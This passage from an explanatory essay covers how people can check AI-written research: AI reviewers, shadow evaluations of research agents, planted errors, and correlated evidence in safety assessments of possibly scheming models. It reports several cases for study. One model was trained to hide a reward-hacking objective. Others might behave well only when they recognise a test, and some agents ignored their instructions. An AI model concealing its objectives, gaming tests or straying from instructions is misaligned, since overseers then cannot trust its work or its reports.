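A better test is to have experts check individual criticisms. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists judged reviews of papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. Of the points that only AI reviewers had raised, 81.8% were correct. However, two AI reviewers made the same criticism of the same part of a paper 20.9% of the time, compared with 3.4% for two humans and 5.1% for a human and an AI. The first AI reviewer therefore adds nearly as much variety to a panel as another person would, and later ones add less.

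People sometimes act on AI criticism. Baumann and colleagues cite a trial at ICLR 2025 in which an AI agent commented on reviewers' reviews, and 27% of the reviewers who received comments revised their reviews.

### Shadow evaluations

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) used what they call a shadow evaluation. They gave an agent the central question of a paper that was not yet public, so the agent could not find the answer online. They wanted judges who knew the question as well as anyone could, so they asked the paper's own authors to grade the agent's answer as if reviewing it for a conference. The authors had already spent months on the problem, whereas conference reviewers typically spend a few hours on a question they may know only slightly.

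They did this with two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. One was about whether researchers can separate and control a language model's personality traits by altering its weights. The other called for a detector that warns when changes in the data are reducing the accuracy of a model that makes predictions from tables. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, including a one-day extension. It also had $3,000 in model credits, more credits for running experiments, and full web access.

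The agents handled all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. But on a scale from 1 to 6, the authors gave the personality paper a 2 and the detector paper a 1, both clear rejections. They found the choice of data and experiments hard to justify and the writing hard to follow. The detector agent had tried a few signals from inside the model without success and concluded that no internal signal could work.

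From the logs, Kirgis and colleagues identify five ways in which the agents failed:

- They misjudged the standard for publishable research. Both dropped promising hypotheses after tests on small datasets that were synthetic or hand-picked, and presented the weak negative results as findings.
- They didn't respond creatively when a design failed. Their first ideas resembled the authors' own, but later ones became narrower and less interesting.
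- They didn't return to the start when an approach was going nowhere. The detector agent ruled out six approaches in its first 14 hours and never tried a fundamentally different one, although it had more than 100 hours left.
- They managed their resources badly. Both finished with more than half of their model credits unspent.
- They drifted away from their instructions. Both papers exceeded the page limit, and one agent never used the paid review it had been told to get.

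When GPT-5.6 Sol attempted the detector task in OpenAI's coding tool, it showed most of the same failings, except that it spent its $3,000 in just over two days. Two questions and a handful of runs are too few to show how often agents fail at open-ended research, and stronger models have come out since.

The research agents could send drafts to outside AI review tools and to a reviewing agent that saw only the finished paper. In fifteen rounds, the reviewing agent never recommended acceptance, and its final reviews raised many of the faults that the authors later found. For example, the AI and human reviews both criticized the personality traits because they looked hand-picked. But the AI reviews listed serious faults alongside many minor ones, and the research agents treated them all alike. They mostly responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats until the papers accurately described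 how little they had shown. When one lenient outside tool recommended accepting early drafts, both research agents gave that recommendation too much weight.

Kirgis and colleagues point out that their evidence can't establish whether AI reviewers can already recognise the bad research that agents can't avoid producing. Both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as perceptive. Giving the same reviewing agent the authors' own papers, with the names removed, would have been a useful control.

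### Bias in the authors' grades

The authors who graded these papers knew that an AI had written them, and might have preferred their own approach to the agent's because they had answered the same questions themselves. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge both problems, and add that their own views could have influenced the study. Some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into a runaway superintelligence, and that doubt is a reason to expect agents to fail at research. The team chose the questions, designed the set-up and interpreted the logs, and may have noticed the failures it expected more readily than those it didn't.

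As a precaution, the researchers asked twelve collaborators for predictions before sharing any results. The median estimate was a 30% chance that a paper would earn at least a weak acceptance. They also repeated one task with another model and published the expert reviews. They report that their co-authors disagree about why the agents failed, with some blaming faulty reasoning and others a lack of creativity. They don't think anyone can run such evaluations without bias, so they recommend that teams with different expectations run them, and they invite adversarial collaborations.

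Bias probably doesn't explain the two rejections, because many of the complaints were concrete and AI reviewers with no competing paper made similar ones. Bias would matter more for an agent's paper that was nearly good enough, because a reviewing author's preference for a familiar method could decide the grade. In that case, the overseer would want a second expert who had never worked on the question.

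### Which statements experts reject

A single grade for a whole paper also doesn't show which of its statements are wrong. In *Kosmos*, Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) asked experts to check reports by a research agent, also called Kosmos, one statement at a time. The agent analyses a dataset and searches the literature for up to 12 hours, then writes up its discoveries. The experts received 102 statements from three reports, without the code or papers behind them. They did their own analysis or search for each statement, then marked it as supported or refuted.

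| Kind of statement | Accurate | Number implied by the percentages |
|---|---|---|
| Result of a data analysis | 85.5% | 47 of 55 |
| Finding from the literature | 82.1% | 23 of 28 |
| Synthesis or interpretation | 57.9% | 11 of 19 |
| All statements | 79.4% | 81 of 102 |

Interpretation statements fared worst, as the four layers of a claim would suggest, but there were only 19 of them, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 36% to 77%. The experts' verdicts on these statements are also the least certain. An expert can rerun an analysis and compare the numbers, but deciding whether two findings together support a biological mechanism takes judgement, and another expert might decide differently.

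The overall figure of 79.4% is a poor guide to any particular statement, especially a report's conclusion, which is the part that most often failed. *When AI Does Science* (2025), a separate test of Kosmos on three radiation biology hypotheses, also had mixed results.

### Planting an answer

If nobody knows the answer to a research question, an overseer can plant a known answer and see whether the reviewers find it. Physicists at LIGO, a pair of American observatories built to detect gravitational waves, did this before they had detected any. In September 2010 a small group secretly moved the detectors' mirrors to imitate the signal from two dense objects spiralling together. The other scientists knew that this might happen, but not when. They spotted the signal within minutes, spent months checking it and drafted a paper to announce it. In March 2011 the group opened a sealed envelope and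 revealed that the signal was fake.

This blind injection tested everything from the instruments to the arguments over the paper's wording. It could show whether the process would miss a real signal, but not how often it would accept a false one. The scientists measured false alarms separately by shifting one detector's data in time relative to the other's, so that any match had to be a coincidence. An overseer likewise needs to test reviewers with both true claims they should accept and false claims they should reject.

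AI researchers have planted known answers to questions that look much fuzzier. In 2025 a team at Anthropic trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective, which was to do whatever it predicted would exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers. For example, it had learned that the system gave higher scores to recipes containing chocolate. It also learned not to admit to this objective. Four other teams then had to work out what was wrong with the model. Three succeeded, but the fourth, which could converse with the model but not examine its weights or training data, did not. The exercise gave the teams a right answer to be scored against, which auditors of a model's objectives usually lack. A goal that arises by accident may leave fainter traces than one trained in deliberately, so success here doesn't guarantee success in ordinary use.

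Sandwiching, which Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021, tests whether non-experts can get good answers from an AI on a task where its ability falls between theirs and that of experts. The experts take no part until the end, when they score the results. In the first experiments, at Anthropic in 2022, people using an unreliable chatbot answered difficult questions better than the chatbot alone or people alone, though not as well as experts. The debate experiments in which judges couldn't read the story used the same idea.

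Sandwiching tests whether a supervision method makes up for missing expertise. It needs experts whose answers everyone trusts, but in a young field the experts may disagree with each other. An overseer could still use it for the parts of a claim that specialists agree on, such as whether the test data leaked into training.

### Estimating the errors nobody found

Software engineers have long used planted errors to estimate how many real ones remain. Suppose an overseer plants 40 errors in a batch of an agent's papers and sends the papers to reviewers, who find 26 of the planted errors and 13 real ones. They found 26/40, or 65%, of the planted errors. If they are equally good at finding real errors, then

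real errors = real errors found / share of planted errors found = 13 / 0.65 = 20

so they missed about seven. The estimate is rough even if that assumption holds. With 40 planted errors, the reviewers' true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 50% to 78%, which would imply between 17 and 26 real errors.

The assumption itself is a bigger problem. Suppose reviewers find all of the conspicuous errors and none of the subtle ones. Before training, the agent's papers contain 100 real errors, with the two kinds in the same proportions as among the planted errors. The developer then trains the agent on reviewers' approval, which removes four in five of the conspicuous errors and none of the subtle ones.

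| Errors | Conspicuous | Subtle | Estimated number missed | Actual number missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted | 26 | 14 | | 14 |
| Real, before training | 65 | 35 | 35 | 35 |
| Real, after training | 13 | 35 | 7 | 35 |

Before training, the method gives the exact number of real errors the reviewers missed. After training, the reviewers again find 26 planted errors and 13 real ones, so the overseer again concludes that they missed seven real errors. They actually missed 35, having found only 27% of the 48 real errors. The estimate is wrong because training changed the agent's errors but not the planted ones.

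In existing tests, detection rates depend heavily on the kind of error. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI system found 71, the worst found 30, and all of them together found 93. The seven they all missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. The study did not measure false alarms, and nobody knows how closely its errors resemble those in real papers.

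Biswas and colleagues planted 783 errors, one at a time, in papers from an earlier AAAI conference. Their system found 63.9%, compared with 42.9% for a model given a single prompt. It found 76% of the errors in technical correctness but only 45% of those about a paper's significance. An overseer could therefore make the same reviewers look good or bad by choosing which errors to plant.

Better test errors come from mistakes that have already got past reviewers, such as those found only when someone tried to build on an agent's result. The overseer should delete necessary information as well as insert false statements, and report a separate detection rate for each type. Reviewers shouldn't know which papers contain planted errors, since they would read those more carefully than usual. These tests don't show how many errors there are of a kind nobody has ever noticed, so the calculated number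 of missed errors is best treated as a minimum.

### Structured ways of asking experts

When the overseer has no better test than expert opinion, the way they collect it can affect the answer they get. In an ordinary meeting, people tend to follow whoever speaks first or is most senior. The Delphi method, which the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, avoids this by collecting opinions anonymously. Experts give their estimates and reasons, read a summary of what the others wrote, and revise their own answers, usually over several rounds.

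The repliCATS project at the University of Melbourne adapted the Delphi method to judge research claims. Each member of a small group reads a claim and privately estimates the probability that it would replicate. The group then compares estimates and discusses the reasons for them, and each member privately makes a second estimate. The project averages the second estimates without requiring the group to agree.

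In a validation study on claims that other researchers had already tried to replicate, the groups classified 84% of the claims correctly, with an AUROC of 0.94. In a later study, participants judged claims from early COVID-19 preprints before researchers ran 29 new replications. Experienced participants classified 61% correctly and beginners 69%, a difference that could be due to chance. Structured groups can thus do better than guessing, but they may be less accurate in a new field, where an overseer would need them most, than on familiar kinds of study.

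These scores are also about replication, which someone can check. There is no known answer against which to score a panel's estimate that a probe detects intent. The overseer can instead ask each expert for predictions that can soon be checked, such as whether the probe will still work on the developer's next model. If an expert does badly on those, the overseer has reason to be cautious about their other opinions. It also helps to have AI reviewers write their opinions before they see anyone else's, because agents copy one another too.

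### Testing the probe's reviewers

The two reviewers of the invented probe disagreed about whether a model that makes a false statement its listener will rely on must intend to deceive, or might only have a habit of making that statement. The overseer can test how well each reviewer tells these cases apart. An engineer trains 20 small models. Ten make false statements only when the listener doesn't already know the truth, and ten make the same statements whoever is listening. The reviewers receive transcripts and probe scores for each model, in the same form as before, and say which kind it is.

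Suppose the reviewer who accepted the assumption gets 11 right, about as many as guessing would, and the one who rejected it gets 17. The overseer then has a reason to prefer the second reviewer's reading of this sort of evidence, and also learns that the transcripts contain enough information to tell the two groups apart.

Before relying on that reviewer, the overseer should repeat the test with models whose habits are harder to spot, such as ones that respond to a few cues about the listener without keeping track of what the listener believes. Even a perfect score would show only that the reviewer can identify the behaviour the engineer trained in. Someone who thinks that intent requires more than adjusting to a listener could accept all of the reviewer's answers and still deny that any of the 20 models intended to deceive.

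## Combining findings that share the same assumptions

Even a reviewer who does well on such tests usually judges one paper at a time, but important decisions depend on many papers. Before a company releases a new model, someone has to combine all the evidence into one estimate of how likely the model is to be scheming, which Bowkis and colleagues call an overall safety assessment. They argue that this assessment can be badly wrong even if every paper behind it has a sound result and states its uncertainty correctly. This happens when the person combining the papers treats them as independent, although they could all be misleading for the same reason.

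They trace this correlated evidence to three sources:

- **Agents.** Research agents that share weights, training data or a reward model tend to make the same mistakes.
- **Reviewers.** Human reviewers have biases in common, so they let the same kinds of error through in paper after paper.
- **Methods.** Papers share techniques, assumptions and theories. For example, ten papers might all take for granted the same theory of why agents behave as they do.

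### Ten papers that agree

Suppose an overseer starts out thinking there is a 20% chance that a model is secretly misaligned. The odds that it is safe are then 80 to 20, or 4 to 1. Ten papers each test the model and report "safe". A test gives that report with probability 0.9 if the model is safe and 0.3 if it is not, so each report triples the odds. If the papers are independent, the final odds are

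4 × 3¹⁰ = 236,196

or about 236,000 to 1.

Now suppose all ten tests assume that the model can't tell a test from ordinary use, and that there is a 10% chance this is false. If it is false, a misaligned model behaves well whenever someone tests it, and each paper reports "safe" with probability 0.9 whatever the model is like. A safe model still gets ten favourable reports with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. A misaligned model can now get them in two ways:

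P(ten "safe" reports | misaligned) = 0.9 × 0.3¹⁰ + 0.1 × 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.000005 + 0.034868

The first term is the chance that ten working tests all missed the problem, and the second is the chance that the tests never worked. The second term makes up almost the whole total and is a tenth of the probability for a safe model, so the ten reports multiply the odds by only 10, to about 40 to 1. The chance that the model is misaligned is 2.4% instead of 0.0004%, although nobody made an error in any of the papers.

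More papers of the same kind hardly help. After *n* favourable papers the odds are 4 / (0.1 + 0.9 × (1/3)ⁿ), which can never exceed 40:

| Favourable papers | Odds of safety if independent | Odds with the shared assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 to 1 | 10 to 1 |
| 3 | 108 to 1 | 30 to 1 |
| 5 | 972 to 1 | 39 to 1 |
| 10 | 236,196 to 1 | 40 to 1 |
| 100 | about 2 × 10⁴⁸ to 1 | 40 to 1 |

Each new paper makes luck a less likely explanation for the agreement, but none tests the shared assumption. The ten papers provide slightly more evidence than two independent ones, which would have given odds of 36 to 1. In *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, Clemen and Winkler (1985) showed for a general class of problems that dependent sources are equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones, and that the value of each further source can fall very quickly.

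The limit in the example is the starting odds divided by the probability that the assumption is false *if the model is misaligned*. The conclusion depends almost entirely on that probability, which none of the papers measured. It could be much higher than 10%, because a misaligned model has more reason to look for signs of a test. If it is 50%, the limit is only 8 to 1.

One commenter on an online summary by Bowkis and colleagues expects people to trust AI-generated papers less, so that millions of them count only as much as thousands of human ones. Discounting every paper by the same amount would reduce overconfidence, but the odds would still grow without limit as papers were added. If the overseer let each paper multiply the odds by 1.5 instead of 3, ten papers would give odds of 231 to 1 and twenty would give 13,301 to 1. The correct odds are about 40 to 1 in both cases.

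### Dependence that is hard to see

Bowkis and colleagues warn that a group of papers can be dependent even if no two of them are. As an analogy, imagine someone tosses two fair coins and notes whether they match. Knowing any one of the three facts (the first coin, the second coin, the match) doesn't help predict either of the others, but any two determine the third. An overseer who compared papers only in pairs could easily notice that two use the same technique, but would miss a connection like this.

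The connections can also change suddenly. Many papers might set aside the possibility that a model deliberately influences how training changes it, which researchers call gradient hacking. That is reasonable while no model can do it, but once one can, all of these papers become unreliable at the same time. Another commenter on the summary compares this to the pricing of complex credit products before 2008. Analysts had estimated how closely the risks were linked using data from years when house prices only rose, and their models failed together when prices fell.

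### How often models make the same mistakes

Correlation between agents would matter less if different language models made different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards. On a leaderboard with 71 models, when both models in a pair got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. On one with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Some wrong answers are more plausible than others, so even unrelated models would probably agree more often than chance. But pairs from the same company shared more errors, and so did pairs of more accurate models, even after the researchers allowed for company and architecture.

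A model reviewing another model's work tends to accept wrong answers that it would have given itself. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025), a large Qwen model judged other models' answers without seeing the correct ones. It rated a small Qwen model 71% correct and a large Llama model 67% correct, but the Llama model did better on a multiple-choice version of the questions, scoring 51% to the small Qwen model's 41%. All nine judges in the study gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, after allowing for accuracy. Across 130 models, mistakes became more alike as the models became more capable.

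Newer models show the same pattern. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judge which of two responses was better. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. The average correlation between their errors, ρ, was 0.56. Hossain and colleagues convert such a correlation into an effective number of independent judges:

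effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

For three judges with ρ = 0.56, the effective number is 3 / 2.12, or about 1.4. Adding more such judges would never raise it above 1/0.56, or about 1.8. A panel of ten judges built from five smaller open models had a correlation of only 0.21, which gives an effective number of about 3.5. The formula describes how precisely a panel's average estimates an error rate, not how accurate a majority vote will be.

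The exact correlations are somewhat uncertain. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) shows that they depend on which models researchers compare, because very similar models disagree too little for researchers to tell a shared blind spot from a hard question. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), which tested models from six companies, the correlation was 0.43 under one way of grading the answers and 0.21 under another.

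These studies also used questions with known answers, but research involves choices that have no known answer. The evidence on those choices is mixed. For *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, Tang and Yang (2026) collected 219,655 research ideas from five agent designs and five language models. Ideas within a research area were 7.5% less spread out than human papers in the same area, even though the prompts asked for novelty. Using a different model helped only slightly. In *ResearchGym* (2026), more than 20 agent runs on one machine-learning problem all combined the same two techniques, under different names.

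On the other hand, Alizadeh and colleagues found that Codex used as varied a set of methods as human teams did on the immigration question, while Claude Code tried nearly three times as many analyses. But both agents' estimates differed from the human ones in the same direction on one outcome, a scale combining several survey questions. The researchers suspect that both agents built the scale from a more uniform set of questions than people did. Agents can therefore vary widely in most of their choices and still share one that affects their results.

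### Mapping shared assumptions

One remedy is to include the papers' shared assumptions explicitly in the calculation. A Bayesian network does this with a diagram in which each node is an uncertain statement and each arrow shows that one statement affects the probability of another. In the example, one node would represent whether the model is safe and another whether it can recognise a test, with arrows from both to each of the ten reports. Software can then do the earlier calculation with dozens of assumptions at once.

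Bowkis and colleagues take this suggestion from safety engineering, where Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, recommend such networks for evidence whose parts are not independent. They use the network to ask "what if" questions and don't advise trusting its output, because people have to guess the input probabilities. For instance, if the chance that the assumption is false were 30% instead of 10%, the odds would fall from 40 to 1 to about 13 to 1.

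A network can also produce results that few people would guess. *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims* (Littlewood and Wright, 2007) modelled a case for a computer system's safety that rested on tests that found no failures and a proof that the system met its specification. The two are connected because if the specification is wrong, the standard for judging the test results is probably wrong too. In one plausible case, adding the proof cut the remaining doubt to a third. In others, a successful proof made the safety claim less likely to be true.

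The ten papers can show how a favourable result might have this effect. Suppose an eleventh paper uses a very difficult test. If models can't recognise tests, a safe model passes 50% of the time and a misaligned one 20% of the time. If they can, both pass 90% of the time. Without the ten papers, a pass would double the odds of safety from 4:1 to 8:1. After the ten favourable papers, a pass lowers the odds from 40:1 to 24:1, because passing such a hard test suggests that the model knew it was being tested.

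The main limitation is that a network contains only the assumptions somebody thought to include, and it is easiest to leave out those that every agent and reviewer takes for granted. Recording even the obvious ones takes effort. A commenter on the summary by Bowkis and colleagues describes building an interface that shows which assumptions and datasets an agent's projects share, so that a fault in one dataset would immediately cast doubt on every project that used it. The commenter had not yet found a version useful enough to replace their ordinary way of working.

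### Evidence that fails for different reasons

A single paper that does not depend on the shared assumption would triple the odds, from 40 to 1 to 120 to 1. No number of additional papers that share the assumption could do that. Testing the assumption can help even more. If a study reduced the chance that the assumption is false from 10% to 1%, the original ten papers would give odds of about 400 to 1.

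A second set of ten papers would do the same if it rested on an unrelated assumption that also had a 10% chance of being false. If the second assumption were false in half the cases where the first was, the odds would be only 80 to 1. Littlewood and Wright note that theory and experiments on backup systems have shown independence to be "extremely elusive", and they suspect the same may be true of arguments.

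Using models from several companies diversifies the evidence less than one might hope. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) estimates that ten copies of one model are worth about 1.4 independent forecasters, and ten different models with typical cross-model correlations about 2.2. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), an auditor from a different model family shared just as many errors with the model it was meant to complement. An overseer should measure how much two models' errors overlap on questions with known answers before treating their findings as independent evidence.

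Hossain and colleagues doubled the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8 by adding five small open models to six leading ones, whose errors were almost unrelated to those of the small models. But the small models also made more errors. The mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 by themselves.

A majority vote may be the wrong way to use a varied panel. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of them, though some of those correct answers must have been lucky guesses because the questions were multiple-choice. Still, when a panel reviews research, an overseer should read the dissenting opinions instead of discarding them.

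Human teams are another source of variety. In the finance experiment, none of the 150 Claude agents used the approach that most human teams chose. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that errors in three models' forecasts had a correlation of 0.77, which by the formula above makes the three worth about 1.2 independent forecasters. It also reports that the combined forecasts of a human community were much more accurate, but warns that people may lose this independence as they rely more on AI. To add much, a human team should therefore choose its methods before seeing what the agents did.

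### Condensing a body of research

The fewer papers an assessment needs, the easier it is to see how they depend on one another. An agent could pick out the most important ones, but the overseer would then have to trust its choice. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having an agent write a few new studies instead, meant to capture what the whole body of research has found. They call this set a compactification. To score it, a second agent reads only the new studies and tries to predict the conclusions of the original papers. Developers could train agents to improve this score, and people would have far less to read and check.

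This is a proposal for future research, and one weakness is that the score rewards agreement with the original papers, whether or not they are right. If a thousand papers share a false assumption, new studies that repeat it will let the second agent predict all thousand conclusions. To guard against this, at least some of the new studies should test the assumptions that most of the original papers depend on. The second agent might also guess many of the conclusions without reading anything, because its training was similar to that of the agents that reached them. The overseer could correct for this by measuring how well the second agent predicts the conclusions without the new studies.

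### Why splitting the question does not solve the problem

Debate and other methods that split a claim into smaller questions can fail on a large body of evidence, because the answers may be hard to recombine. Debate usually treats the claim as a deductive argument, in which the conclusion is true if every step is true, so combining the answers is easy. In a safety assessment, each answer is a probability, and the answers are correlated. Suppose a judge considers the ten papers one by one and correctly concludes that each triples the odds of safety. Multiplying these answers still gives 236,000 to 1, because none of them accounts for the correlation.

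A good opponent in a debate might usefully point out the shared assumption, but the judge would then have to decide how likely the assumption is to be false, which may be as hard as judging the original claim. Recent theory has not removed this difficulty. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) replaces the average-case guarantees of prover-estimator debate with worst-case guarantees, but its protocol handles exactly the same problems, those that split into parts in a sufficiently stable way. Nobody has shown that assessments built from correlated research split this way.

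Researchers can at least measure how well agents combine findings that share assumptions. Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing agents' predictions on sets of related events with known outcomes. For example, an agent that forecasts ten regional elections should recognise that one national polling error could make all ten forecasts wrong.

### Ten papers on the deception probe

Suppose agents have written ten papers on the invented probe, and all ten conclude that it detects when a model intends to deceive. The overseer began with even odds on that claim. Each paper had an 80% chance of a favourable result if the claim is true and 40% if it is false, so each doubles the odds. If the papers were independent, the odds would be 1,024 to 1.

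The overseer lists what the papers share and finds that eight of them use the rule the two reviewers disagreed about. The rule counts any knowing falsehood as intentional deception if the listener is likely to rely on it. If such falsehoods are often only a habit, a probe that only detects false statements would do just as well in all eight papers. The other two papers instead vary what the listener knows during a conversation and check whether the probe's score changes when the model changes its story.

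| Chance that the rule is wrong | The eight papers multiply the odds by | Odds after all ten papers |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.7 | 39 to 1 |
| 25% | 4.0 | 16 to 1 |
| 50% | 2.0 | 8 to 1 |

The other two papers together multiply the odds by 4, so if the rule has a 25% chance of being wrong, they count for as much as the eight. The table also shows how the reviewers' disagreement about the rule affects the odds. If the reviewer who accepts the rule gives it a 10% chance of being wrong and the one who rejects it says 50%, they should end up at 39 to 1 and 8 to 1. Further papers that use the rule would not bring them closer.

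The overseer then notices that all ten papers extract the model's activations with the same piece of code. Suppose the code has a 5% chance of containing a fault that would give each paper an 80% chance of a favourable result even if the claim is false. Odds of 16 to 1 in favour of the claim then fall to about 9 to 1. Someone can check the code for such a fault in a day.

To test the rule, which takes a little longer, the overseer reruns a sample of scenarios from the eight papers, this time telling the model that the listener already knows the truth. If the model keeps making the same false statements, most of the statements labeled "deceptive" were probably habitual, and the eight papers support only the narrower claim about false statements. If it mostly stops, the rule is more credible and the eight papers are stronger evidence of deception.
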